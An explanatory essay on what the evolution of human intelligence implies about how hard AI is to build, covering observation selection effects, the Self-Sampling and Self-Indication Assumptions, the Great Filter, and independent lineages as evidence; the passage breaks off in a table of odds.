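# What the Evolution of Human Intelligence Shows About How Hard Intelligence Is to Produce

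## The evolutionary argument and the selection effect that weakens it

Human-level intelligence is the ability to match human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Natural selection produced it on Earth without foresight or aim. The evolutionary argument for optimism about artificial intelligence (AI) is that if evolution produced human intelligence without planning, engineers, who can plan, can probably produce it too. Writers on AI have made this argument since at least the 1970s, and forecasters still use evolution as a reference point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes a forecasting model that uses the computation performed over the course of natural selection as one guide to how much computation a human-level machine might need.

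A selection effect weakens this argument, because any being that can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve. Humans would therefore find that intelligence evolved on Earth whether evolution produces it on most planets with life or on almost none. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out this problem and asked which evidence about evolution remains useful despite it.

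### The comparison with flight

Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford University, made an early optimistic case in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). He pointed out that birds, bats and insects had achieved heavier-than-air flight long before humans did. The intelligent animals around us, he thought, should likewise give engineers "great confidence" that they can build intelligence "in short order". He also used flight to explain why AI had disappointed so far. Steam-powered aircraft failed because their engines were too weak for their weight, and Moravec reckoned that the computers of his day fell short of the human nervous system by a factor of about a million, so he proposed using faster hardware.

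Two years later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) spelled out the principle behind the analogy. If a device is too difficult for human technology to build, he reasoned, nobody should expect to find it in living things either. And if something did evolve, then designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He also softened the timing, replacing "in short order" with a time span similar to that of other technological accomplishments. The principle is strong because it rules out the possibility that evolution produced, by enormous luck, something that engineers could not find.

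The AI pioneer John McCarthy doubted the conclusions of the 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that nothing guaranteed that the AI ideas of the time would reach human level even with a billion times the processing power. He did not discuss luck, but he remarked that some possible designs are not possible products of evolution, so something hard for evolution may not be hard for a designer.

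It does come up, briefly, in the best-known philosophical version. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, then humans can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are things like disasters or a decision not to build it. Chalmers supports the conditional by arguing that evolution is an unintelligent process, and that intelligent beings should in principle be able to make whatever such a process can make, much faster.

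Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument, one of which is that evolution may have needed "an enormous amount of luck". He responded by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who believes in supernatural help or extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise, which Chalmers still found plausible. This change makes the argument's structure clearer, but it also makes the first premise harder to support. The claim that evolution produced human intelligence is about as secure as anything in biology. Once it also rules out extraordinary luck, it becomes a claim about how probable that outcome was, and the history of a single planet where intelligence evolved does not obviously show how probable it was.

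### Two reconstructions

Shulman and Bostrom separated two arguments that the slogan "evolution did it" runs together. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is tractable, whatever method engineers end up using. Slightly reworded, it goes:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
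3. If it was non-hard for evolution, building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

One can read this argument as a claim that the space of possible algorithms contains programs that would show human-level intelligence on hardware people can build, and that a search for one need not be hopelessly long. How long it takes depends on facts nobody knows, such as whether a chain of small improvements leads all the way to such a program or stops partway.

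Shulman and Bostrom accept the historical premise and are willing to grant that engineers will eventually do things that are not extremely difficult. They say more about the inference from how difficult intelligence was for evolution to how difficult it is for engineers. This inference relies on optimism about human problem-solving, which needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. But anyone optimistic enough to think engineers will solve even the problems that are extremely difficult for evolution doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

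Some optimism seems reasonable. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Shulman describes evolution as setting an upper bound on the difficulty of producing intelligence. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but proved relatively easy for modern civilisation. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, and explores improvements close to what already exists. Humans have less time and fewer resources, but they can use theory and foresight to direct their search. If directed search is much faster, the difficulty for humans should be well below the bound.

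But an upper bound is informative only if it is reasonably low. If evolution succeeded here only because it had an enormous number of planets to try on, an engineer learns almost nothing from the bound. The speed-up is also open to dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which returns to the flight analogy, discusses the objection that engineers may have to do what evolution did and evolve a large population over many generations.

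Shulman and Bostrom's other reconstruction, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, embraces that possibility. A genetic algorithm is a program that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. The argument keeps the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that this was non-hard, and then continues differently:

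- Computers will before long be fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant optimisation that natural selection performed on the way to us.
- So genetic algorithms will before long yield results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence among them.

This version requires much less ingenuity from engineers. It depends instead on how much computing power is needed to match natural selection, which one can try to estimate, although Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the amount is low enough to be feasible.

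Both reconstructions require that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The argument from problem difficulty takes evolution's success as evidence that the problem is manageable. The dependence is less obvious in the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which relies on an estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution. If nearly every planet with life fails to produce intelligence, a faithful rerun of one Earth's worth of evolution will almost certainly fail too, and an engineer would have to simulate a vast number of planets before one run succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's estimate that very roughly 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever existed on Earth, but point out that this figure takes no account of other planets.

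### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

To see whether Earth's history supports the shared premise, Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and are easy to discover. A smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to the human level. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life gets there. (The figure is an illustration, a one followed by a thousand zeros, and nobody has measured anything of the kind.)

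Every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligent life on its own planet, whether Hard or Non-hard Intelligence is true. Planets where evolution got stuck at bacteria or worms have nobody to record it. Civilisations are common if Non-hard Intelligence is true and extremely rare if Hard Intelligence is true, but even in the second case a large enough universe will contain some, and some cosmological theories make the universe infinite. In either case, a civilisation that studies its fossils and ancestry will find a history leading from single cells to itself.

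This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places that produce observers get observed. It is a kind of selection bias, which Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* describes as occurring when a sample looks random but does not represent the population it came from. One example in the paper is a net that lets small fish escape. Someone who knew a lake only from the catch would overestimate the size of its fish, and we may similarly overestimate how often evolution produces people because we know it only from a planet that has them.

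The selection effect takes away a reason for believing that intelligence was easy to evolve, but it isn't evidence for Hard Intelligence. Someone can still find Non-hard Intelligence plausible on other grounds, such as what neuroscience suggests about how brains work.

### Why sonar is better evidence

The selection effect weakens only some inferences from what evolved on Earth. Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, the ability of bats and dolphins to find their way by echoes. Because both evolved here, a naive engineer might conclude that both are roughly what four billion years of evolution can be expected to produce on a typical planet with life, and that sonar and AI are therefore about equally difficult. Shulman calls the inference "sensible" for sonar and "suspect" for intelligence, because we could have found ourselves on a planet without sonar but not on one without intelligence.

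A little probability theory makes the difference exact. The likelihood of a piece of evidence, under some hypothesis, is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayesian updating is the rule for changing one's mind in proportion to likelihoods. For two competing hypotheses it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × ratio of the two likelihoods

Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose someone thinks two hypotheses are equally likely, one that echolocation exists on 100 percent of planets with observers like us and the other that it exists on 1 percent of them. Echolocation does exist on Earth, which is 100 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. The even odds become 100 to 1, so the person should now be about 99 percent confident that echolocation is common.

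The same calculation applies to intelligence. Among planets with observers, the share on which intelligence evolved is 100 percent whether Non-hard Intelligence or Hard Intelligence is true. The ratio of the likelihoods is therefore 1, so the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not, alone, change the odds a person gave before looking at Earth's history.

That result depends on two assumptions. The first is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which we reason as if we were random draws from the observers who actually exist. The second is that only evolved intelligent beings count as observers. Philosophers dispute SSA. If we add the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, our existence becomes strong evidence for Non-hard Intelligence.

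Under SSA, we lose evidence about much more than intelligence. We were bound to find in our past whatever our ancestors needed in order to become us, however improbable it was. Shulman and Bostrom's list of places where luck might have played a part runs from the origin of life through complex cells and nervous systems to humans, and also includes the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics. Sonar is an exception because humans did not descend from anything that needed it. Its presence shows that sonar is relatively easy to evolve *given* a planet that already has whatever observers require, but not how hard those conditions were to produce.

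Like sonar, flight was not needed for humans to evolve, so we could have evolved on a planet with no flying animals. Birds, bats and insects are therefore evidence that flight is within evolution's ordinary reach. The 1976 analogy fails because human intelligence cannot be used as the same kind of evidence about intelligence. We had to be intelligent to consider the question at all, however rarely intelligence evolves.

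### Looking off the human line

Moravec, however, also drew on other animals. He wrote of "several examples" of intelligence, and opened his essay with clever animals: an octopus that pulled the cork from a sealed fishbowl to get at a lobster, crows that outwit people, and elephants that plug their bells with mud before raiding a plantation at night. The anecdotes vary in quality, and McCarthy thought the speculation about contests of wits between sperm whales and giant squid "far out". But the argument Moravec drew from such animals differs importantly from the two-premise version, because octopuses are not our ancestors and people could have evolved on a planet where no mollusc was ever clever.

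A lineage is a line of descent, such as the one leading to humans or the one leading to octopuses. The last common ancestor of two lineages is the most recent ancestor they share. In convergent evolution, similar traits arise separately in different lineages, as wings did in birds, bats and insects. Two lineages are independent for a trait only if the trait arose in each after they split.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. It lived at least 560 million years ago, on the dating that Shulman and Bostrom use. Octopus memory and tool use must therefore have developed separately from ours. This independent origin provides evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve that our own line can't, though how much depends on how similar the two kinds of intelligence are. Nerve cells don't provide this kind of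 evidence, because both lineages inherited them from that ancestor. They count as a single origin on our own line, and because of the selection effect we would observe that origin however unlikely it was.

It helps, then, to divide the path to human intelligence into three stretches:

- The first stretch runs from lifeless matter up to the first nervous systems.
- The middle stretch runs from those nervous systems to clever animals such as crows, elephants and octopuses.
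- The last stretch runs from clever animals to humans.

Evolution could have needed extraordinary luck on any one of these stretches and ordinary luck on the others, so evidence about one may not apply to the rest. The clever animals provide evidence about the middle stretch, but little about the first, which all of them share with us, or the last, which none of them completed. Nobody has to reinvent the chemistry of the cell to write a program, so a stroke of luck there would matter less to AI than one in the design of brains. McCarthy noted that most of the roughly two billion years in Moravec's account were apparently spent on the lower levels, perhaps even on life before sex.

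Shulman and Bostrom combine convergence with the timing of evolution on Earth. Timing limits how many hard steps, meaning necessary changes with an expected waiting time longer than the planet stays habitable, our evolution could plausibly have included, and how many of those could be recent. They conclude that these considerations leave the objection from the selection effect either "wholly or moderately defused", depending on which rule for reasoning about observers is right. Under SIA, the objection loses nearly all its force. Under SSA alone, they find mixed evidence, with perhaps moderate support for the evolutionary argument. The evidence counts against many particular ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, especially between the first nervous systems and the cleverest animals, but it remains consistent with the general hypothesis that intelligence was exceedingly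 hard to evolve. Their conclusion covers only the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Even if that premise is true, the argument still has to connect what evolution could do to what engineers can do.

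## What our own existence shows: two rules for reasoning about observers

Whether our existence is evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve depends on how you should reason about being one observer among many. The two leading rules, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), give very different answers. Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from your reference class, the set of actual observers you count yourself among. SIA adds a preference for hypotheses with more observers like you. Below, as in Shulman and Bostrom, "SIA" refers to the two assumptions together and "SSA" to self-sampling alone.

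### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, each alone in a room, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You know all this, and you are in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

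Under SSA, with everyone in the rooms as the reference class, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 until you see your room number. Until then, you have learned only that you are in a room, which is true of everyone however the coin landed. Then you discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in those rooms, but if it landed tails, only ten people in a thousand are. Your discovery is therefore 100 times as likely on heads, so the odds of heads rise from 1:1 to 100:1, which is a probability of 100/101, or about 99 percent.

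Under SIA, you instead multiply the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of people in it whose situation you cannot tell apart from your own, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Before you see your room number, ten people are in your situation if the coin landed heads and a thousand if it landed tails, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Once you know you are in one of the first ten rooms, ten people share your situation either way, so the odds are even again.

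Learning your room number shifts the odds by a factor of 100 under both rules, but the rules differ on the odds before you learn it. Under SSA, the fact that you exist doesn't change the odds, while under SIA it favors the crowded world by 100 to 1. SIA's reasoning is that more people means more chances for one of them to be you. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* compares this to fishing, since you are more likely to catch something if the lake is full of fish. A supporter of SSA will reply that the coin was fair and that you have been told nothing about how it landed.

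### From rooms to planets

The universe would contain far more observers under Non-hard Intelligence than under Hard Intelligence, just as one result of the coin toss creates far more observers than the other. As the comparison with sonar showed, our existence does not change the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence under SSA if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings.

If the number of planets with life is the same on both hypotheses, Non-hard Intelligence yields about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Under SIA, someone who began with even odds should therefore end up at 10^1000 to 1 for Non-hard Intelligence. Almost no evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom write that even if everything else we knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a follower of SIA should still happily bet ten billion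 dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. SIA would thus secure the premise that the evolutionary argument most needs, without any fossil evidence.

### What tempers the SIA result

The figure of 10^1000 comes from counting civilisations. Under SIA, however, we should count observers whose observations match ours, and past a certain point more civilisations can mean fewer such observers.

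We observe that humans arrived late, about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, a date that is also used in Carter's timing argument for another purpose. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, most planets that produce it would do so when they were young, so there would be more civilisations overall but fewer late ones like ours. By itself, our late arrival seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence usually takes several billion years and evolves on many living planets but is not guaranteed on any.

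We also see no sign of other civilisations. If they were common, one might have colonised the Earth before humans evolved, or made itself visible, and then nobody would be making our observations. The Great Filter is whatever barriers keep lifeless matter from regularly turning into civilisations that others can see. Those barriers could come before intelligence, for example if life rarely starts or brains rarely develop, or after it, if interstellar travel is practically impossible or civilisations nearly always destroy themselves.

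Under SIA, the empty sky is mostly evidence for a late filter rather than evidence that intelligence is rare. *SIA doomsday* explains why with a model in which a thousand planets pass through stages and only one reaches the last stage, wherever the filter lies. If the filter comes before our stage, one planet gets as far as we have. If it comes after, all thousand do, so SIA gives a late filter a thousand times the weight. Shulman and Bostrom add that even someone who started with only 0.1 percent credence in explanations of the empty sky that allow intelligence to evolve easily would end up overwhelmingly preferring them.

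This supports the claim that evolving intelligence is easy, but most of its other implications are unwelcome. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied three rules for reasoning about observers to the filter and found that all of them raise the estimated risk of human extinction, although SSA gives different results with some parameters. Grace also reasoned that advanced AI should be better than humans at overcoming obstacles to interstellar travel, so if nobody overcomes them, we should be less confident that AI of that power is possible. The rule that supports the premise about evolution therefore counts somewhat against the most ambitious version of the conclusion about AI.

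A small model shows how ease of evolution trades off against an empty sky. It comes from the statistician Radford Neal's work on an alternative to both rules, which in this setting gives the same results as SIA. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, lets p measure how readily intelligent life arises. A factor f measures how apt civilisations are to settle or contact other planets, and V measures how much of space and time they could have reached us from. The expected number of species that would have interfered with our history is then fpV, and the chance that none did is roughly e^(−fpV). So the chance that someone exactly like you exists is proportional to

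p × e^(−fpV)

Raising p makes you more likely to exist when p is tiny, but less likely once p passes 1/(fV), because another species then probably gets here first. You are most likely to exist at the value of p where we would expect about one other species to have reached us, so it is not very surprising that none has. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, an essay on why we see no aliens, similarly concludes that under SIA the favoured frequency of civilisations is roughly the highest that does not make the empty sky too unlikely.

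Neal also checked what happens to a single factor in p, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular. He gave this chance an initial average of 0.111. The average rose to 0.137 if other species could never interfere, but stayed at 0.111 with a large potential for interference (V = 10). When many factors could explain why observers are fairly common, and the empty sky limits how common they can be, the estimate for any one factor rises little. This result holds for the moderate uncertainty Neal assumed, about five orders of magnitude in p. It does not support the hypothesis that intelligence arises on only one in 10^1000 planets.

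One qualification comes from Bostrom's simulation argument. If computer simulations of brains could be conscious, and advanced civilisations ran enough of them, simulated people with our observations could vastly outnumber unsimulated people. Under SIA, even a small initial probability that we are simulated then becomes a near certainty, because there would be so many more observers like us if we were. The number of such observers would depend mainly on how much computing civilisations can do. Intelligence would need to evolve only often enough for civilisations to claim most of the resources suitable for computation, since any further civilisations would just divide the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but that Hard Intelligence still has negligible probability under SIA.

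Simulations also change the gloomy result about the filter. A filter that stopped every civilisation soon after our stage would leave nobody to run simulations, which would remove most of the observers that SIA counts. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* discusses this effect. It also points out that, on one estimate, scientists' uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. Without SIA, the filter could therefore easily come before intelligence, so our failure to see other civilisations cannot be strong evidence that it comes after.

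### Objections to SIA

An obvious objection to SIA is that it yields firm conclusions about biology from almost no biological evidence. Critics usually illustrate this with the story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA declares the first theory a trillion times more likely. When physicists report an experiment that refutes it, the philosopher dismisses the result, reasoning that the chance they made a mistake or committed fraud is much greater than one in a trillion.

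The problem gets worse with infinities. If you give any probability above zero to a world containing infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises it to 1. A reader in an online discussion of Shulman and Bostrom's paper blamed whoever so casually put a probability on infinitely many observers. But cosmologists have serious theories in which the universe is infinite, and giving those theories no probability would also be dogmatic.

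SIA has committed defenders. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* argues that your existence is evidence, that it is more probable if there are more people, and that you should update on it as you would on any other evidence. Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, openly sides with the Presumptuous Philosopher. He grants that the result is counterintuitive, but thinks that accepting it clears up many other problems and that rejecting it creates worse ones. Even so, he dislikes how the rule breaks down in infinite cases.

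Neal's defence is more useful here because it separates two versions of the story: one in which the theories differ about the size of the universe, and one in which they agree about its size but differ about how densely observers fill it. Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ about density, and Neal argues that SIA gives the right answer in that case.

He imagines that a few intelligent beings, made of plasma and magnetic fields, live in the atmosphere of every star, whatever is happening on its planets. Those in our Sun wonder whether intelligent life on planets is common, and then they discover us. They would have existed whether or not we did, so for them our existence is ordinary evidence that such life is common. If we and they shared everything we know, it would be odd to still disagree about how common it is. We agree with them under SIA, but not under SSA if each group takes only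 its own kind as the reference class.

A supporter of SSA can restore agreement by putting both groups in one reference class. But then, before they look at any planets, the star-beings must favour the theory on which planet-dwellers are rare, because that theory makes it less surprising that they are star-beings. Discovering us then only cancels this bias. Neal finds this reasoning hard to believe, so the companions give some support to SIA, though they don't prove it.

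Such companions don't help when the theories differ in the size of the universe. If one theory gives the universe 10^24 galaxies and another 10^12, the star-beings find the trillionfold preference for the larger universe as unreasonable as we do. Neal draws no conclusion from such cases because he thinks we have little basis for saying how probable cosmological theories were to begin with.

### Objections to SSA and the choice of reference class

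SSA requires a reference class of observers, but nobody has specified who belongs in it. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, ask whether the class should contain only humans, or also pangolins, ants, ant colonies and supercomputers. Under SSA, the weight of a hypothesis depends on the *proportion* of the class that shares your evidence, so adding pangolins changes the answer. SIA avoids this problem because it also multiplies by the size of the class, so the size cancels out and only the number of observers who share your evidence matters.

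Even in God's Coin Toss, the answer depends on the choice of reference class. If the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in one of the first ten rooms, everyone in it has made that discovery whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 100/101.

The same goes for the evolution of intelligence. SSA left the odds unchanged because the reference class contained only beings who can ask the question. Suppose we include every animal with a brain, and that simple animals are about equally common on both hypotheses. If Hard Intelligence is true, almost every member of the class is something like a worm or a fish, and members with human intelligence are extremely rare. They are much less rare if Non-hard Intelligence is true. Finding yourself human would then favour Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of roughly 10^1000, about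 as much as under SIA. So the claim that our existence is no evidence either way depends on leaving crows and octopuses out of the class, and it isn't clear why that would be correct.

Neal thinks nothing could justify choosing one reference class over another. Bostrom has compared the choice to choosing the probabilities one starts from, which many people are comfortable doing. Neal answers that starting probabilities express beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who matters. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, objects that the classes are arbitrary and correspond to nothing physical. *Antropocentric Bias* goes further and argues that this whole style of reasoning is unconnected to the selection effects that statisticians study.

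The best-known problem for SSA is the Doomsday Argument. Suppose you are roughly the 60 billionth human, and you initially think it equally likely that 100 billion humans will ever live or that we will settle the galaxy and number 100 trillion. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your position is 1,000 times as probable if the total is 100 billion, so you should put the odds of settling the galaxy at 1 to 1,000. If archaeologists then found evidence that an extra 100 billion people had lived in prehistoric China, Neal calculates that this would move you later in the sequence, raise the smaller total to about 200 billion, and double the odds of settling the galaxy. He considers it absurd that a discovery about prehistoric China could change those odds.

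SSA can also be as presumptuous as SIA. Neal imagines someone who expects at most 10^12 humans ever to live and thinks that Jupiter may be home to 10^16 intelligent beings. If the reference class includes all intelligent observers, then under SSA, being human lowers the odds that the Jupiter-beings exist by a factor of 10,000, even if no one has observed the planet. This effect disappears under SIA.

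### The size of the universe

Both rules need at least one observer to exist, and this puts a limit on how neutral SSA can be. Suppose there are N planets with life, and each has an independent chance p of producing intelligence. The chance that a given planet fails is 1−p, and the chance that they all fail is (1−p)^N. The chance that intelligence evolves somewhere is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Under SSA, our existence rules out worlds without observers, so it lowers the probability of hypotheses on which observers were unlikely to exist anywhere.

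Neal generously estimates that the observable universe has about 10^22 planets, assuming a planet with life around every star. With N = 10^22, the formula gives the following results.

| Chance per planet (p) | Chance that intelligence evolves anywhere |
|---|---|
| 10^-20 | almost 1 |
| 10^-22 | about 63 percent |
| 10^-23 | about 10 percent |
| 10^-24 | about 1 percent |
| 10^-1000 | about 10^-978 |

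If the observable universe were all there is, our existence would be evidence against Hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^978, even for someone who rejects SIA. SSA stays neutral only among hypotheses on which observers were likely to evolve somewhere, which for 10^22 planets means values of p well above 10^-22. Far below that value, the chance that observers evolve at all is very nearly N × p, so a hypothesis with ten times the chance per planet gets ten times the support. SIA would give the same ratio, so the two rules differ only when the universe is large enough that observers were likely to evolve somewhere.

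We don't know how large the universe is beyond the part we can see, so it makes sense to consider size and difficulty together. Suppose the universe is either small, with 10^22 planets with life, or large, with 10^1010, that intelligence is either Hard or Non-hard, and that the four combinations are equally likely at first. Observers are improbable only if the universe is small and intelligence is Hard. Under SSA, our existence eliminates that combination and leaves the other three at about a third each. The probability of Non-hard Intelligence therefore rises from a half to two thirds, as does the probability of a large universe. If astronomers then showed that the universe is large, the probability of Non-hard Intelligence would fall back to a half. If they showed that it is small, Non-hard Intelligence would be nearly certain. How much SSA users can learn from our existence therefore depends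 on cosmology, and Neal notes that most current cosmological theories favour an infinite universe.

Some philosophers reject half of this reasoning. Ian Hacking and Roger White, discussing whether our universe is one of many, argued that attempts elsewhere do not make an unlikely success here any likelier. Hacking's example is a gambler who sees a double six and infers that the players must have been rolling for a long time. The inference is a mistake because that roll had the same chance of coming up double six however many came before it. By the same reasoning, other planets did not make intelligence more likely on Earth, so our existence should not be evidence for a large universe.

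Isaacs and colleagues reply that the comparison leaves out our ignorance of which universe we are in. The gambler can pick out this roll before it lands, but nobody could have picked out our universe before it had anyone in it. They compared three rules, including SSA and SIA, in a toy case where each universe has a one in ten chance of containing a person. Finding yourself alive favours four universes over one by a factor of 4 under SIA and about 3.4 under SSA. They also proved that the result extends beyond these rules. If universes are independent and each has the same chance p of containing life, and if your evidence concerns only what happens inside your own universe, then any rule that satisfies a few modest conditions will count life as evidence for n universes over one, as long as n is less than 1/p. They acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised. But the same arithmetic applies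 to planets, which suggests that the gambler is the wrong model for our case.

### Conditioning on everything you know

A different response is to drop both assumptions and go back to ordinary probability. Neal proposes full non-indexical conditioning, in which you update on all your evidence, including every detail of your memory, but ignore the "indexical" fact that the memories are yours. For each hypothesis, you ask how probable it is that *someone* with exactly those memories exists. This method doesn't require a reference class.

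An example from Isaacs and colleagues, with three people and a fair coin, shows why the detail matters. On heads, one person sees a red light and two see green, and on tails two see red and one sees green. If you see red, you should think tails twice as likely as heads. But if you condition only on the fact that someone sees red, you learn nothing about the coin, since someone sees red either way. Neal's method avoids this by including everything else that distinguishes you, down to your taste in music. A particular person who fits that description has a two in three chance of seeing red on tails and a one in three chance on heads, so tails correctly comes out twice as likely.

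To apply the method to evolution, suppose each planet where intelligence evolves has some tiny chance ε of producing a person with exactly your memories. With N planets and a chance p of intelligence evolving on each, the probability that such a person exists is about ε × N × p. Both ε and N are the same for Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, so the likelihood ratio between the hypotheses is the ratio between their values of p, about 10^1000 in favour of Non-hard. SIA gives the same figure, and Neal shows that the two methods agree in general as long as the universe is not so large that duplicates of you are likely. This is a challenge for anyone who suspects that SIA is an extra assumption added to get a result, because here the result comes from ordinary conditioning.

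The method has problems of its own. *Anthropics* objects that it is inconsistent over time. Suppose there is either one copy of you or a thousand identical copies, with equal probability. Someone with your memories exists in both cases, so the method gives even odds. Now each copy sees a long random number. Someone who remembers the number you saw is about a thousand times more likely to exist if there are a thousand copies, so the odds jump to about 1,000 to 1 in favor of a thousand copies. You could have predicted this jump before seeing any number, and a rational person who expects to change their mind in a particular way should normally do so right away.

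The other difficulty is the size of the universe. Neal estimates that human brains can hold around 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories, so the universe would have to be almost unimaginably big for a second person with your memories to be likely. A universe with 10^1000 planets is large enough to give Hard Intelligence a good chance of producing someone, but far too small to make such a duplicate likely. In an infinite universe, however, everyone who could exist does exist, with probability 1, provided conditions vary enough from place to place. Your memories would then be certain to occur whatever else was true, and so would every misleading experimental result, which threatens to make all observation useless. Tomasik accepts that the method works well for small finite cases and runs into trouble for a sufficiently large multiverse. For now, Neal advises ignoring infinity, as everyone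 does in daily life, and expecting that better theories will remove it or that it will turn out not to matter for questions like these. If he is wrong and we apply the method to an infinite universe, the factor of 10^1000 disappears, and the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence return to what they were under SSA.

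## Why independent lineages are better evidence than our own

The selection effect guarantees that each innovation intelligence requires will appear once on the line that leads to the observers, but not that it will appear again on a branch that had already split off. A second origin is therefore ordinary evidence, as sonar is, and Shulman and Bostrom use such cases to test the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The test matters most under SSA, since under SIA our existence already favours that premise overwhelmingly.

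### How much a second origin adds

The origin of life shows the difference in numbers. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable, and many writers have concluded that it starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, checked this reasoning with a model in which life has a constant chance λ per billion years of starting on a planet like the young Earth. Beings who could think about the matter took nearly 4 billion more years to evolve. If they always need about that long, nobody could live on a planet of the Earth's age where life started late. So the model divides the chance that life started as early as it did by the chance that it started early enough for us to be here:

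(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

Here a is the longest life could have taken to start, given the earliest evidence of life, and b is the longest it could have taken while still leaving time for us to evolve. The expression approaches 1 when λ is very large and a/b when λ is very small. Life's early start can therefore favour a high rate over a low one by a factor of at most b/a, however low the low rate is. This limit is 15 with optimistic dates (a = 0.2 billion years and b = 3 billion years) and only 1.1 with conservative dates.

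Now suppose that life also started on Mars, that neither planet seeded the other, and that λ is the same on both. Our existence did not depend on Martian life, so we don't divide its probability by anything. If Mars had half a billion years in which to produce life, that probability is 1 − e^(−λ/2), which shrinks towards zero as λ does. If λ is 10^-11, which Spiegel and Turner equate with life starting roughly once per galaxy, the probability is 5 × 10^-12. Finding life on Mars would therefore favour a high rate over this one by a further factor of 200 billion. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, makes a similar correction for our existence in a model that also covers the evolution of intelligence.

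### Three lineages out of ten

The same reasoning applies to branches of life on a single planet. Suppose ten lineages besides ours descend from the same simple ancestor, each had a chance p of evolving complex cognition, and three did. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured p, and what counts as one lineage is partly a matter of choice.

The probability that exactly three of the ten succeed is

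120 × p³ × (1 − p)⁷

where 120 is the number of ways to pick three lineages from ten. If p is 0.3, this comes to about 27 percent. If p is 10^-6, it comes to about 1.2 × 10^-16. The three successes therefore favour p = 0.3 over p = 10^-6 by about 2 × 10^15 to 1.

Given that somebody is doing the calculation, our own lineage was certain to have succeeded whatever p is, so it should multiply the ratio by 1. Counting it as an ordinary success, to make four out of eleven, would wrongly multiply the ratio by another 0.3/10^-6, or 300,000. The table compares the two ways of counting for different numbers of successes.

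| Successes among the ten other lineages | Odds for p = 0.3 against p = 10^-6 | Odds if we wrongly add our own lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 35 | 8,500 to 1 |
| 1 | 12,000 to 1 | 4 × 10^9 to 1 |
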